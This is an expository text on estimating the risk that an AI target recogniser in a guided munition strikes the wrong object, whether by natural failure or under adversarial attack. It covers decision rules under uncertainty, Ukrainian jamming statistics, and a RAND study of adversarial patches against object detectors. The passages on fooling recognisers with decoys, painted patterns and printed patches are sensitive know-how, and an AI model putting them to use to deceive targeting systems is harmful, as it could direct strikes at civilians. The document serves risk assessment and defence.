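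Records of past attacks can also give a misleading value for q. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two types of attack and two groups of attackers:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for each group, and A looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If this pushes attackers from A to B, each of them becomes about twice as likely to succeed. Records of attacks on an older munition could mix specialists and ordinary soldiers in the same way.

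Ezell and Collins objected in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The logic is correct, but invented examples cannot show how often expected loss misleads in practice, and its usefulness as a first indicator depends on that.

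The two sides also disagree less than their exchange suggests. The figure of 576,000 uses only probabilities the defender already has and the knowledge that the attacker can investigate B. An analyst who followed the advice of Ezell and colleagues and conditioned on this information would reach the better decision. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, but they object to putting a number directly on the attacker's choice and leaving out the reasons for it.

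### Models that produce an attack probability

Cox's alternative was a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each available defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage. Suppose the munition's makers can either cut the painted pattern's success rate to 10% and leave the heat source's at 25%, or cut the pattern's to 18% and the heat source's to 15%. Concentrating on the pattern is better if the enemy will always use paint. But if the enemy picks the best remaining method, q is 0.25 when the makers concentrate on the pattern and 0.18 when they spread the work, so they should spread it.

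This comparison needs no value for a if the enemy would attack equally often either way. A model that the National Academies published in an appendix to a 2008 report likewise minimises the maximum risk from an attacker. But the official dividing money between snow imagery and resistance to decoys still needs to know how common attacks will be. A two-level model also requires an assumption about what the attacker can observe. An enemy unaware of the remaining weakness might keep using paint, and the maximum would then overstate the risk.

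In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua show how a model can calculate the probability of an attack. Standard game theory looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. To calculate one, analysts usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both assign the same probabilities to what they do not know. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide such information.

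They assume instead that the attacker chooses whatever brings the greatest expected benefit, and that the defender is uncertain how the attacker judges benefits and chances. The defender describes this uncertainty with probability distributions. A computer draws one set of values and beliefs from these distributions, works out what an attacker with those values and beliefs would do, and repeats this thousands of times. The defender's estimate of a is the share of draws in which the attacker decides to attack.

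Their example is a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft. The defender believes the threat comes from one type of terrorist with probability 0.8 and from another with probability 0.2. In 10,000 draws for each type, the first attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%. The weighted average gives an attack probability of 0.75. At that probability, the expected value on the defender's scale is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

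The 0.75 depends on inputs that Rios and Rios Insua chose for illustration. Their terrorists value a failed hijacking at zero and usually value not attacking only slightly more, so they have little to lose by trying. If the defender believed that the terrorists cared more about staying out of prison, the same procedure would give a lower probability. The estimate could be much too high without changing the decision about marshals, because with the defender's values marshals are the better choice at any attack probability above about 0.31. R is more sensitive to such an error, since halving a nearly halves R when attacks account for most of it.

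The attacker's choice can also depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the defender expects of the attacker, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until the defender has no more relevant information. There they use a distribution that favours no particular answer, and check whether a different one changes the recommendation.

Another of their examples shows how much the success of a defence can depend on what the attacker knows. A defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and the chance that an attack fails equals the share of resources at the site attacked. The attacker does not know the division, but will see any resources that she moves. She believes that he overestimates the share at Site 1. In the model, she should move 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, and he will then attack Site 2 with probability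 0.94. If this probability is right, an attack fails about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if she moves nothing. But if a spy has told him the true division, he will attack Site 1, which has 35% of the resources left, so the attack will fail only 35% of the time.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several approaches to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They concluded that judging directly what an attacker will do is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Models of the attacker's decision help by breaking this judgement into parts and showing how the risk shifts when the defence changes. An intelligence analyst may find it easier to say what an attacker wants and knows than to give a probability such as 5%. The resulting value of a is still a judgement, and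 will be wrong if the analyst has misunderstood the attacker's aims.

### Hardening the recogniser

Suppose the munition's makers improve the recogniser so that painted patterns work 10% of the time instead of 30%. If a stays at 0.05 and the enemy keeps using paint, R falls from 0.016 to about 0.006. If the enemy switches to heat sources, which work 25% of the time, R falls only to about 0.013, a quarter of the improvement the makers had promised. Attackers in laboratory tests of such defences often make this kind of switch.

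The enemy could also change how often it attacks:

| Enemy's response to the improvement | a | q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Switches to heat sources | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| Keeps using paint, three times as often | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Keeps using paint, a third as often | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

An enemy might attack three times as often if it needs a certain number of wrong engagements, for example to turn local people against the force using the munition. This would cancel the benefit of the improvement.

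A worst-case claim can allow for the change of method. If the adversary bound had covered heat sources as well as paint, the makers could have claimed a level no lower than 0.30 before the improvement and 0.25 afterwards, and the official would have known this before paying. But even the strictest claim about q doesn't limit how often the enemy attacks.

The last row of the table shows deterrence. Each attack uses the enemy's labour and materials and may expose its soldiers. If these burdens vary evenly from one opportunity to the next, an enemy that finds every present attack worthwhile at a 30% chance of success might find only a third of them worthwhile at 10%. The attack part of R then falls by a factor of nine, from 0.015 to about 0.0017, because the enemy attacks less often and each attack is less likely to succeed. An analyst who kept a at 0.05 would underestimate the improvement.

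Ezell and colleagues give a possible real-world example of this effect. According to an earlier study, equipment to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles. Brown and Cox also argue that a defender can reduce the threat by revealing credible information about its research and countermeasures. They point out that deterrence has no counterpart in safety analysis, since announcing a better design does not make a machine part fail less often.

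Deterrence works only if the enemy learns of the improvement and believes in it. A military that publishes its test results for this reason may also help the enemy choose a method of attack. A report that painted patterns succeed only 10% of the time would discourage soldiers from using paint, but it might lead specialists to try heat. The enemy may also stop attacking this munition and attack another weapon in the same force instead. If so, the fall in R overstates the benefit to the force as a whole.

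These responses matter when an official compares bids. The rival recogniser in the earlier example had p = 0.004 and q = 0.10. At a = 0.05, its R was about 0.009, compared with 0.016 for the original. If its resistance deters two-thirds of attacks, its R is below 0.006. If heat sources fool it 25% of the time and the enemy uses them, its R is about 0.0163, slightly worse than the original's 0.0160. Intelligence analysts would therefore need to estimate a separately for each bid, and testers would need to try the same range of attack methods on both recognisers.

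## Decision theory: whether the two claims share a scale

Asking intelligence analysts for a separate value of a for each bid assumes that an attack has a probability. Adding aq to (1 − a)p also assumes that officials can count a wrong engagement caused by an enemy on the same scale as one that nobody intended. Critics who reject either assumption may call the two claims incommensurable, meaning that they share no scale. They may be making any of three objections, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is about probability, since testers can sample p as a frequency, while a is at best somebody's degree of belief. The second is about logical form, since p is an average over conditions, while a worst-case claim covers every attacker within the bound. The third is about values, and applies if an official thinks that the two kinds of wrong engagement are different wrongs and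 that avoiding one does not make up for the other.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, accepts probabilities for ordinary failures but not for attacks. Software with a hidden flaw will occasionally enter a harmful state in normal use, and the frequency gives a probability of harm. Once people know how to exploit the flaw, the chance of harm depends on their access, skill and motives, which can change from week to week while the software stays the same. He thinks no engineering concept could supply the probability that someone able to set off an attack has just argued with a lover and wants to do damage.

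An attack can also invalidate a frequency that engineers measured correctly. In Ladkin's example, an electrical safety device malfunctions about once a year, and the safety analysis relies on that rate. An intruder who gets in through a smart meter reprograms the device to malfunction, and does so again the day after someone resets it, so the malfunction now happens daily.

Instead of a probability, Ladkin rates each weakness by how few barriers remain between it and harm. His scale has five levels, shown here with examples for the munition:

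| Level | State of the weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows of it | The network misreads a certain stripe pattern, but no one has noticed |
| 2 | Someone knows of it, but has no way to exploit it | Enemy engineers know that stripes confuse the network, but not which stripes cause a strike |
| 3 | An exploit exists | The enemy has a stencil that makes a shed look like a tank |
| 4 | An exploit that alters the system exists, with a way to get it in | The enemy has altered software and a bribed technician |
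| 5 | That exploit is in place | The altered software is in the munition |

An attack through the system's normal inputs needs no internal access, so for painted sheds the scale ends at level 3. Ladkin's full rating gives the highest level for attacks from outside and for attacks from inside, notes whether each needs a person to trigger it, and adds the severity of the harm. He describes the rating as a measure of possibility.

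The levels depend on facts that investigators can look for, such as whether a stencil exists, but they are less useful for choosing between weapons. Misleading inputs for neural networks take little computation to find, so most recognisers would probably reach level 3 soon after an enemy captured one, and two rival bids would get the same rating. An official choosing between snow imagery and resistance to decoys also needs to know whether to expect attacks in one use out of 20 or one out of 2,000, and the rating doesn't include that.

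Bayesians reply, as Ezell and colleagues did, that a probability is a degree of belief and can apply to any uncertain event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which supports this reply. If a person's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, they act as if they had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. One condition is that the person can compare any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which both have the same result. On this view, an official who chooses consistently between weapons already acts on some value of a.

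The reply is compatible with much of what Ladkin wrote. He argued that engineers should not estimate an enemy's motives, which leaves open whether intelligence analysts could.

Two researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for optronics worked out what a common scale would look like. Beyerer and Geisler, in *A Quantitative Risk Model for a Uniform Description of Safety and Security*, put all sources of danger into one set and give the whole set a distribution of degrees of belief. The set has four parts: random events such as technical faults, carelessness, attacks as a means to something else (robbery, for example), and attacks for their own sake, such as vandalism. The total risk is a sum of three terms:

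risk = expected loss from unintended incidents + expected loss from attacks + cost of the protective measures.

If every wrong engagement counts as one unit of loss, the first two terms are the two parts of R. Beyerer and Geisler add up the expected losses from accidents over all weak points, because an accident can strike any of them. For attacks, they count only the loss at the weak point a rational attacker would choose, which is the one that offers the greatest benefit after effort and likely punishment.

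One method calculates the probability of an attack, *a*, by multiplying the probabilities of motivation, power and occasion. An analyst might estimate a 50% chance that the enemy wants to fool the recogniser, a 40% chance that it has the skill, and a 25% chance that it gets an opportunity in a given use, which makes *a* equal to 0.05. The multiplication is correct only if each later figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. An enemy that wants to fool the recogniser will try to acquire the skill, so the 40% should be the chance that an enemy with the motive has the skill.

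The framework shows that accidents and attacks can share a scale without contradiction, but it cannot show that a particular value of a is right. Beyerer and Geisler call estimating the probabilities "far from trivial". When attacks are rare, there is often too little data for ordinary statistics, and they see degrees of belief as the only alternative. They also set aside a part of the risk that nobody can model, and can only hope that protective measures will not increase it by more than they reduce the rest.

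Two equal degrees of belief can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with one that nobody has ever tossed. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. One analyst could set a at 0.05 because the enemy attacked 50 of the last 1,000 uses, and another could choose the same figure from a hunch that deserves no more weight than 20 observations. Both would report R as 0.016. But if the enemy attacked the next use, the first analyst's estimate of a would barely move, while the second's would rise to about 0.095.

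Many people treat such cases differently when they bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, which together violate the sure-thing principle.

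Researchers still dispute whether this is a mistake, and some experiments have found the pattern less common than is generally believed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed that people choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet may have rigged it. An official who makes the same choices about an enemy has better grounds for suspicion than someone betting on an urn, because the enemy can change the odds.

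One alternative to a single number is the set of all probabilities the evidence allows. The analyst with the hunch might then say only that a lies between 0.01 and 0.10. But the official needs a rule for deciding with a range, and most of these rules give some special weight to the worst case.

### Averages and worst cases

The two claims can be combined arithmetically despite their different logical forms, because a proven maximum for q also limits the average of q over any mix of attackers the bound covers. It is harder to decide how much weight to give this limit when nobody can justify a single value of a.

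Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, studied a cautious rule. A person with a set C of possible probability distributions values an option f by its lowest expected utility:

J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

For the munition, this means calculating R with the highest value of a, which is 0.10 if a is between 0.01 and 0.10. The original recogniser then has an R of 0.031. Its rival, with p = 0.004 and q = 0.10, has an R of about 0.014, so the official buys the rival.

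Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule exactly when their preferences meet five conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Suppose paint fools one recogniser 30% of the time and heat sources never do, while a second recogniser has the opposite weakness. If the official doesn't know which method the enemy will use, either recogniser alone could fail in 30% of attacks. A fleet with half of each would fail in 15% of attacks whichever method the enemy chose, if the enemy could not tell which kind was coming. An official who thought paint and heat equally likely, and cared only about the average, would see no advantage in the mixed fleet.

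The rule can be far too pessimistic if the range for a is wide. With no information about a, the official compares recognisers only on q. A recogniser that failed in 9% of all uses, attacked or not, would then rank above the rival, which fails in 10% of attacks and only 0.4% of other uses. Over 1,000 uses without an attack, choosing the first recogniser would lead to about 90 wrong engagements instead of 4.

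The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. His rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases:

H = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision maker's optimism. For the same range of a, the result with α = 0.5 is halfway between 0.004 and 0.031, or about 0.017.

Hurwicz's original version was for people who cannot assign any probabilities, and it considered only the best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he derived this restriction from conditions that seem harmless. One is that it should not matter which state of the world brings which result. Another is that splitting a state into two with the same result should make no difference. Suppose two recognisers both fail at a rate of 0.0004 in daylight and 0.30 under attack,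 but over snow one fails at 0.0064 and the other at 0.20. A person who followed the conditions would still be indifferent between them. Most people would also require that an option be preferred if it is better in one state and no worse in any other, but this contradicts the other conditions. Someone who refuses to estimate how often it snows must therefore give up either this requirement or one of Hurwicz's conditions.

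Another compromise, proposed by Hodges and Lehmann and later by Ellsberg, values an option as a weighted average of its result under the analyst's best estimate and its worst result in the range. The weight on the first result is the analyst's confidence in the estimate. If the best estimate is a = 0.05 and the analyst has 60% confidence in it, the figure is 0.6 × 0.016 + 0.4 × 0.031, or about 0.022.

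R rises in a straight line as a increases, so each of these rules gives the same figure as the original formula with some particular value of a:

| Rule, for a between 0.01 and 0.10 | Resulting figure | Value of a that gives the same R |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| Best estimate with 60% confidence | 0.022 | 0.07 |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | 0.031 | 0.10 |

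Under these rules, the official therefore still has to choose a number, but replaces part of a judgement about the enemy with a judgement about how cautious to be. This substitution is easier to defend if the official states it openly. Even then, the 0.07 in the third row is not a forecast of how often attacks will happen.

The same caution applies to the contamination model, which statisticians developed for measurements that mostly follow a known pattern but include a small share of gross errors. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, describe a person who is almost sure of a probability distribution µ, but fears with weight ε that it is completely wrong. The person then considers every distribution of the form (1 − ε)µ + εν, where ν can be anything. The lowest expected utility in this set is

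(1 − ε) × expected utility under µ + ε × worst possible utility.

Suppose µ is the operational profile, under which the recogniser fails at rate p, and the worst condition anyone considers possible is an attack that succeeds at rate q. The formula becomes (1 − ε)p + εq in terms of failures. With ε = 0.05 it gives 0.016, the same value as R with a = 0.05.

The arithmetic is identical, but ε measures how far the analyst distrusts the operational profile, while *a* measures how often the enemy attacks. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) likewise defines ε as the amount of error in the original distribution that someone considers possible. A ceasefire could reduce *a* to zero while ε stayed at 0.05, because the testers might still have sampled the wrong season. Better data on conditions in the theatre could reduce ε without affecting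 *a*. An official who mistook ε for a forecast of attacks might spend money on resistance to decoys when the need was for a better sample of ordinary scenes.

An analyst can use both weights. In the earlier example with ordinary soldiers and specialists, R was about 0.0066. If the analyst also gives 2% weight to the possibility that this model is wrong and every use will meet the strongest attack, the figure becomes 0.98 × 0.0066 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 0.012. Nearly half of that comes from distrust of the model. Berger and Berliner also considered narrower sets that restrict ν, and an analyst who could rule out the more absurd possibilities would get a lower figure.

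### The break-even attack probability

An official who has to accept or reject a weapon may not need a value for a at all. If the acceptable limit for the combined figure is L, the break-even attack probability a* is the value of a at which R just reaches L:

(1 − a*)p + a*q = L
p + a*(q − p) = L
a* = (L − p) / (q − p).

With p = 0.001, q = 0.30 and L = 0.01, a* is 0.009 / 0.299, or about 3%, so the recogniser meets the limit if the enemy attacks fewer than about one use in 33. The formula applies when L lies between p and q. A recogniser with p above 0.01 would exceed the limit even if the enemy never attacked it, and one with both rates below 0.01 would meet the limit however often the enemy attacked.

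The official can now ask the analysts whether a is above or below 3%, which is often an easier question. Two analysts who put a at 0.05 and 0.50 disagree by a factor of ten, but both would reject the recogniser. A third who puts a below 0.02 would accept it, so the official would know to investigate why the third analyst disagrees with the other two. The threshold also helps the official decide which intelligence is worth collecting. Narrowing a range of 0.01 to 0.10 down to 0.01 to 0.02 would be useful because the official could then accept the recogniser. Narrowing 0.05 to 0.10 down to 0.07 to 0.08 would not change the decision, since both ranges are above 3%.

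*Objective and Subjective Rationality* formalises this idea. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability distribution in the set. Suppose the alternative to the recogniser is an older weapon with a known failure rate of 0.01. If the whole range of a is below 0.03, the recogniser is the better choice under every distribution. If the range runs from 0.01 to 0.10, the better choice depends on the distribution. A choice can then still be "subjectively rational" in the sense of Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose rule would favour the older weapon because R reaches 0.031 at the top of the range.

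The break-even value is also a convenient way to compare bids, since it shows how much hostility each recogniser can tolerate before its combined figure exceeds the limit:

| Recogniser | p | q | a* for L = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 0.30 | 3.0% |
| Original, with 10% doubt about the worst-case claim | 0.001 | 0.37 | 2.4% |
| Original, hardened against paint and heat | 0.001 | 0.10 | 9.1% |
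| Rival | 0.004 | 0.10 | 6.3% |
| Rival, if heat sources fool it 25% of the time | 0.004 | 0.25 | 2.4% |

How far an official can rely on a* depends on whether p and q are upper limits. Raising either one lowers a*, so if both are upper limits, an attack probability below 3% is safely acceptable and one slightly above might be too. If q is only a red team's success rate, the recogniser could exceed the limit even with attacks well below 3% of uses.

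The method does not remove the other difficulties with a, since the enemy can still respond to the new recogniser or to a leaked estimate. The limit L also needs a justification, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 would more than double a*, from 3% to 6.4%. If the enemy will attack either the whole fleet or none of it, 3% becomes the tolerable chance that an entire campaign comes under attack. An official who can accept an average of one wrong engagement in 100 may not accept a 3% chance of about 300 wrong engagements in 1,000.

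### Separate limits and what they protect

Separate thresholds would avoid all this. Suppose the limits are 0.001 for p and 0.30 for q. System A, with p = 0.0009 and q = 0.29, passes both. System B, with p = 0.0011 and q = 0.05, fails because its natural failure rate is slightly too high. The expected numbers of wrong engagements in 10,000 uses are:

| Attack probability (a) | System A (passes) | System B (fails) |
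|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.0008 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 154 | 35 |

B has the lower combined figure whenever a is above about 0.0008, or one attack in 1,200 uses. The official would have to believe that attacks will be rarer than that to prefer A on the basis of R. Testers would also need around 200,000 random tests of each system to distinguish a p of 0.0009 from one of 0.0011 with reasonable confidence, so the rule depends on a difference smaller than most test programmes could detect.

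The usual defence is that the limits are duties or minimum standards, which were never meant to be traded against each other. A car with bad brakes fails inspection even if its headlights are excellent. Similarly, a military might owe civilians a weapon that rarely strikes them through its own error, whatever the enemy does. Responsibility also differs, because an enemy who paints a shed to attract a strike shares the blame.

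Philosophers test whether two values share a scale by slightly improving one of the options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone can't rank a career in the military against one in the priesthood. If the two careers were equal in value, a slightly higher military salary would settle the choice. If it does not, the careers are incommensurable. Similarly, if an official could not compare ordinary failures with failures under attack, cutting system B's failure rate under attack from 0.05 to 0.01 would not make them choose B over system A.

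An official without an exact exchange rate can often still reach a decision. One approach is to compare the options at every possible exchange rate and rule out any option that always ranks below some other one. At a = 0.05, B is better than A at every exchange rate that counts a wrong engagement under attack as at least one-sixtieth as bad as an ordinary one. Shared blame hardly justifies an exchange rate below one-sixtieth, since the people in the shed die either way. The exchange rate might even need to be greater than one, because an enemy who can choose the victim may pick an ambulance over a tractor.

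A stricter reading gives the duty about ordinary failures absolute priority, so no improvement in q can make up for even the smallest excess in p. Such preferences are consistent, though they violate continuity, one of the standard conditions of expected utility theory. They are hard to believe here, because the official would sacrifice more than 100 lives in a heavily contested campaign to avoid two extra failures in a peaceful one.

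Minimum standards are easier to defend as a way of screening weapons than as a way of ranking them. If the official rejects B, he or she need not buy A, and could instead send B back to its makers, who would only need to lower p from 0.0011 to 0.001. Fixed limits are also harder to manipulate, because a supplier cannot meet a limit on q by arguing that attacks will be rare. In 1968, US officials likewise set separate numerical limits for nuclear weapons in different circumstances.

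However, someone still has to choose the limit on q, and that choice can easily depend on a view about the enemy. Limits of 0.001 and 0.30 keep R below 0.01 only if a is below 0.03. To guarantee the same R, the limit on q would have to be about 0.09 at a = 0.10, but could be 0.90 at a = 0.01. Unless the official has an independent reason for choosing 0.30, such as a legal duty or the performance of human gunners under the same deception, the choice relies on an unstated attack probability.

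Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, suggested a way to limit the worst case while still using an estimate of the probabilities. A statistician finds the smallest worst-case risk among the available procedures, decides how much more risk than this to tolerate, and picks the procedure within that margin that has the lowest average risk under the estimate. For the two original bids, the smallest worst-case failure rate is the rival's 0.10. A margin of 0.05 excludes the original recogniser, whose worst case is 0.30, whatever the estimate of a. With a margin of 0.20, both bids qualify, and the original wins if a is estimated at 0.01 while the rival wins if it is estimated at 0.05. The official must still use judgement to set the margin, but a bad estimate of the attack probability can no longer lead the official to accept a weapon whose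 worst case exceeds the best on offer by more than that margin.

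## Records and expert estimates: how well attack probability is known

An official who uses the break-even method only needs to know whether the attack probability, a, is above or below about 3%. The most direct evidence would be a log of which earlier uses took place under attack. If 50 of 1,000 uses did, the 95% confidence interval for a would be about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the official could reject the recogniser without further intelligence.

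That interval assumes that each use had an independent chance of attack. If the 1,000 uses instead came in 20 raids of 50, and the enemy attacked every munition in one raid and none in the other 19, the log would still show 50 attacks in 1,000 uses. But it would be a sample of 20 raids with one attack, and the interval would widen to between 0.1% and 25%. Missile interceptions in Ukraine cluster in this way. RUSI's *Iskander*, a study of a Russian missile by a British defence think tank, reports that defenders often intercept either all the missiles in an attack or none. Russian planners therefore probably cannot rely on the average interception rate when they decide how many missiles to fire at a target.

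### Battlefield counts

The war in Ukraine has produced many figures on interference with drones and guided weapons. Most concern electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the radio signals a drone needs to navigate or stay in touch with its operator, while spoofing feeds it false ones. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that does both. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal, so the unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel.

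Ukraine's air force reports how many drones Russia launched each night, how many Ukrainian forces shot down, and how many were "lost" to electronic warfare. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives these counts for two nights in 2024, from an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. The counts cover Shahed-type attack drones and, on the second night, decoys. The last column is calculated from the others.

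| Night | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" | "Lost", as a share of all launched | "Lost", as a share of those not shot down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% | 85% |
| 1–2 December | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% | 86% |

The think tank took the rise from 22% to 45% as a sign that Ukrainian electronic warfare had improved, but the counts also fit another explanation. Among the drones that nobody shot down, the share that went missing hardly changed. If drones usually meet gunfire and missiles before jamming, the jamming worked about equally well on both nights and the air defences did worse. If they meet the jamming first, its success rate roughly doubled.

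They also don't give the share of drones that met jamming, which an analyst would need to estimate an attack probability. Some of the drones that crews shot down, and some that reached their targets, had probably flown through jamming first. For the December night, the share could be 45% if jamming affected only the missing drones, lower if some of those broke down, or as high as 100%.

Other published figures have similar gaps. The 7th Air Assault Corps, a Ukrainian formation, reports in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses "up to 95%" of enemy drones, which is its best result rather than its usual one. *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 84.1% of the missiles and drones Russia launched between September 2022 and October 2024 were intercepted or went missing, a figure that combines interceptions with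 probable jamming. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russians in just under ten months, and that it has video of every hit. This total counts people hit, so it cannot show how many flights failed or how many failures involved jamming.

Even a good count can go out of date within months. Ukraine began using GMLRS guided rockets in the summer of 2022. Ukrainian military data in RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) put their hit rate at close to 70% in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often close to 8% in 2025. RUSI attributes the fall to Russian air defences that learned to track and engage the rockets, while Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* adds that electronic warfare plays a significant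 part. The hit rate alone is not enough to separate the two causes. RUSI also notes that the right combination of weapons, intelligence and electronic warfare can raise hit rates again.

Rates have also moved in the attacker's favour. Petriv reports in *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* that the share of Russian drones reaching their targets rose from 5% in the first quarter of 2025 to around 15% in the second. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) show in *A war of drones* that the share of all long-range drones that Ukraine intercepted began to fall.

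A rate from one part of the front may not apply to another either, because the attacker can change routes. After the unit that Laichter and Moroziuk visited installed a new jammer, Russian drones began to avoid its position. The number of drones jammed there would have fallen even though the jammer was working.

The side being jammed can also change its equipment. Some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind them, so they have no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Suppose jamming affects 60% of flights by radio-controlled drones and none of the others. The switch to fibre-optic drones would then cut the share of all flights affected from 48% to 18%, even if the enemy's jamming stayed the same.

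### Why jamming rates are not attack probabilities for AI

All these figures concern radio links, navigation or interception, and none covers attempts to fool an AI component that recognises targets. Jamming the link between the munition and its operator does not change the pictures the recogniser receives from the camera or how accurately it classifies them. Jamming also tends to stop a strike, whereas failure for the munition means striking the wrong object.

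Jamming can still affect the recogniser indirectly. A force might use the recogniser more where links are unreliable, which would give an enemy more chances to attack it. Spoofed navigation could also send the munition to an area with unfamiliar buildings and vehicles, where the recogniser's natural failure rate is higher. An analyst would have to decide whether to count a failure there as the result of an attack, since the enemy caused it without showing the recogniser anything deceptive.

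The share of uses under jamming puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on a, because an enemy may jam every drone in a sector without painting any sheds, or paint sheds where it has no jammers. But the figures do suggest that an enemy will use a method widely once it has one that is cheap and works. A recogniser might face almost no attacks for months and then face them in half of its uses, in which case an average of 0.05 for the whole war would describe neither period.

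### The feasibility of attacking military AI

There is no record of attacks on recognisers, but analysts can ask how hard such attacks would be. The best-known answer comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to US military systems than academic research implied.

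The researchers built the study around an imagined search for a valuable enemy asset. One side uses AI to analyse camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, while the other tries to keep the asset hidden. For the camera images, the researchers drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached patches to the Jeep, printed with patterns designed to confuse three object-detection models, and assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of those models.

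When the researchers added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches were much less effective. They distracted the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy hiding something from distant surveillance would need patches at least the size of football fields.

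They also argued that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden even if a patch worked in 99% of frames. At 30 video frames a second, the model would still recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than the calculation suggests.

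Limited knowledge of the target was a smaller obstacle. In a separate test on a simple image classifier, an attacker with complete knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither the training data nor the design still cut it to 18%. Keeping a recogniser's design secret may therefore do little to lower an attack's success rate. Zhang and colleagues warn that results vary between models, and they recommend secrecy anyway because attacking an unknown design takes more effort.

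Cruder methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones. A carefully calculated change to voice recordings reduced a model's accuracy in identifying speakers from 82% to 70%. Adding static instead reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. On simulated radar images, metal reflectors reduced a standard detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56.

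These findings would support a low value of a for calculated patterns meant to hide large objects from distant cameras. They are much weaker evidence about the munition, because the study left out decoys and other deception that makes a model detect something that isn't there. An enemy hiding a vehicle must prevent detection in nearly every frame, but one who wants a shed struck may need the model to misidentify it only briefly, depending on how many frames the munition requires before it attacks. The munition may also come closer than a surveillance drone, and the printed patches worked best at close range.

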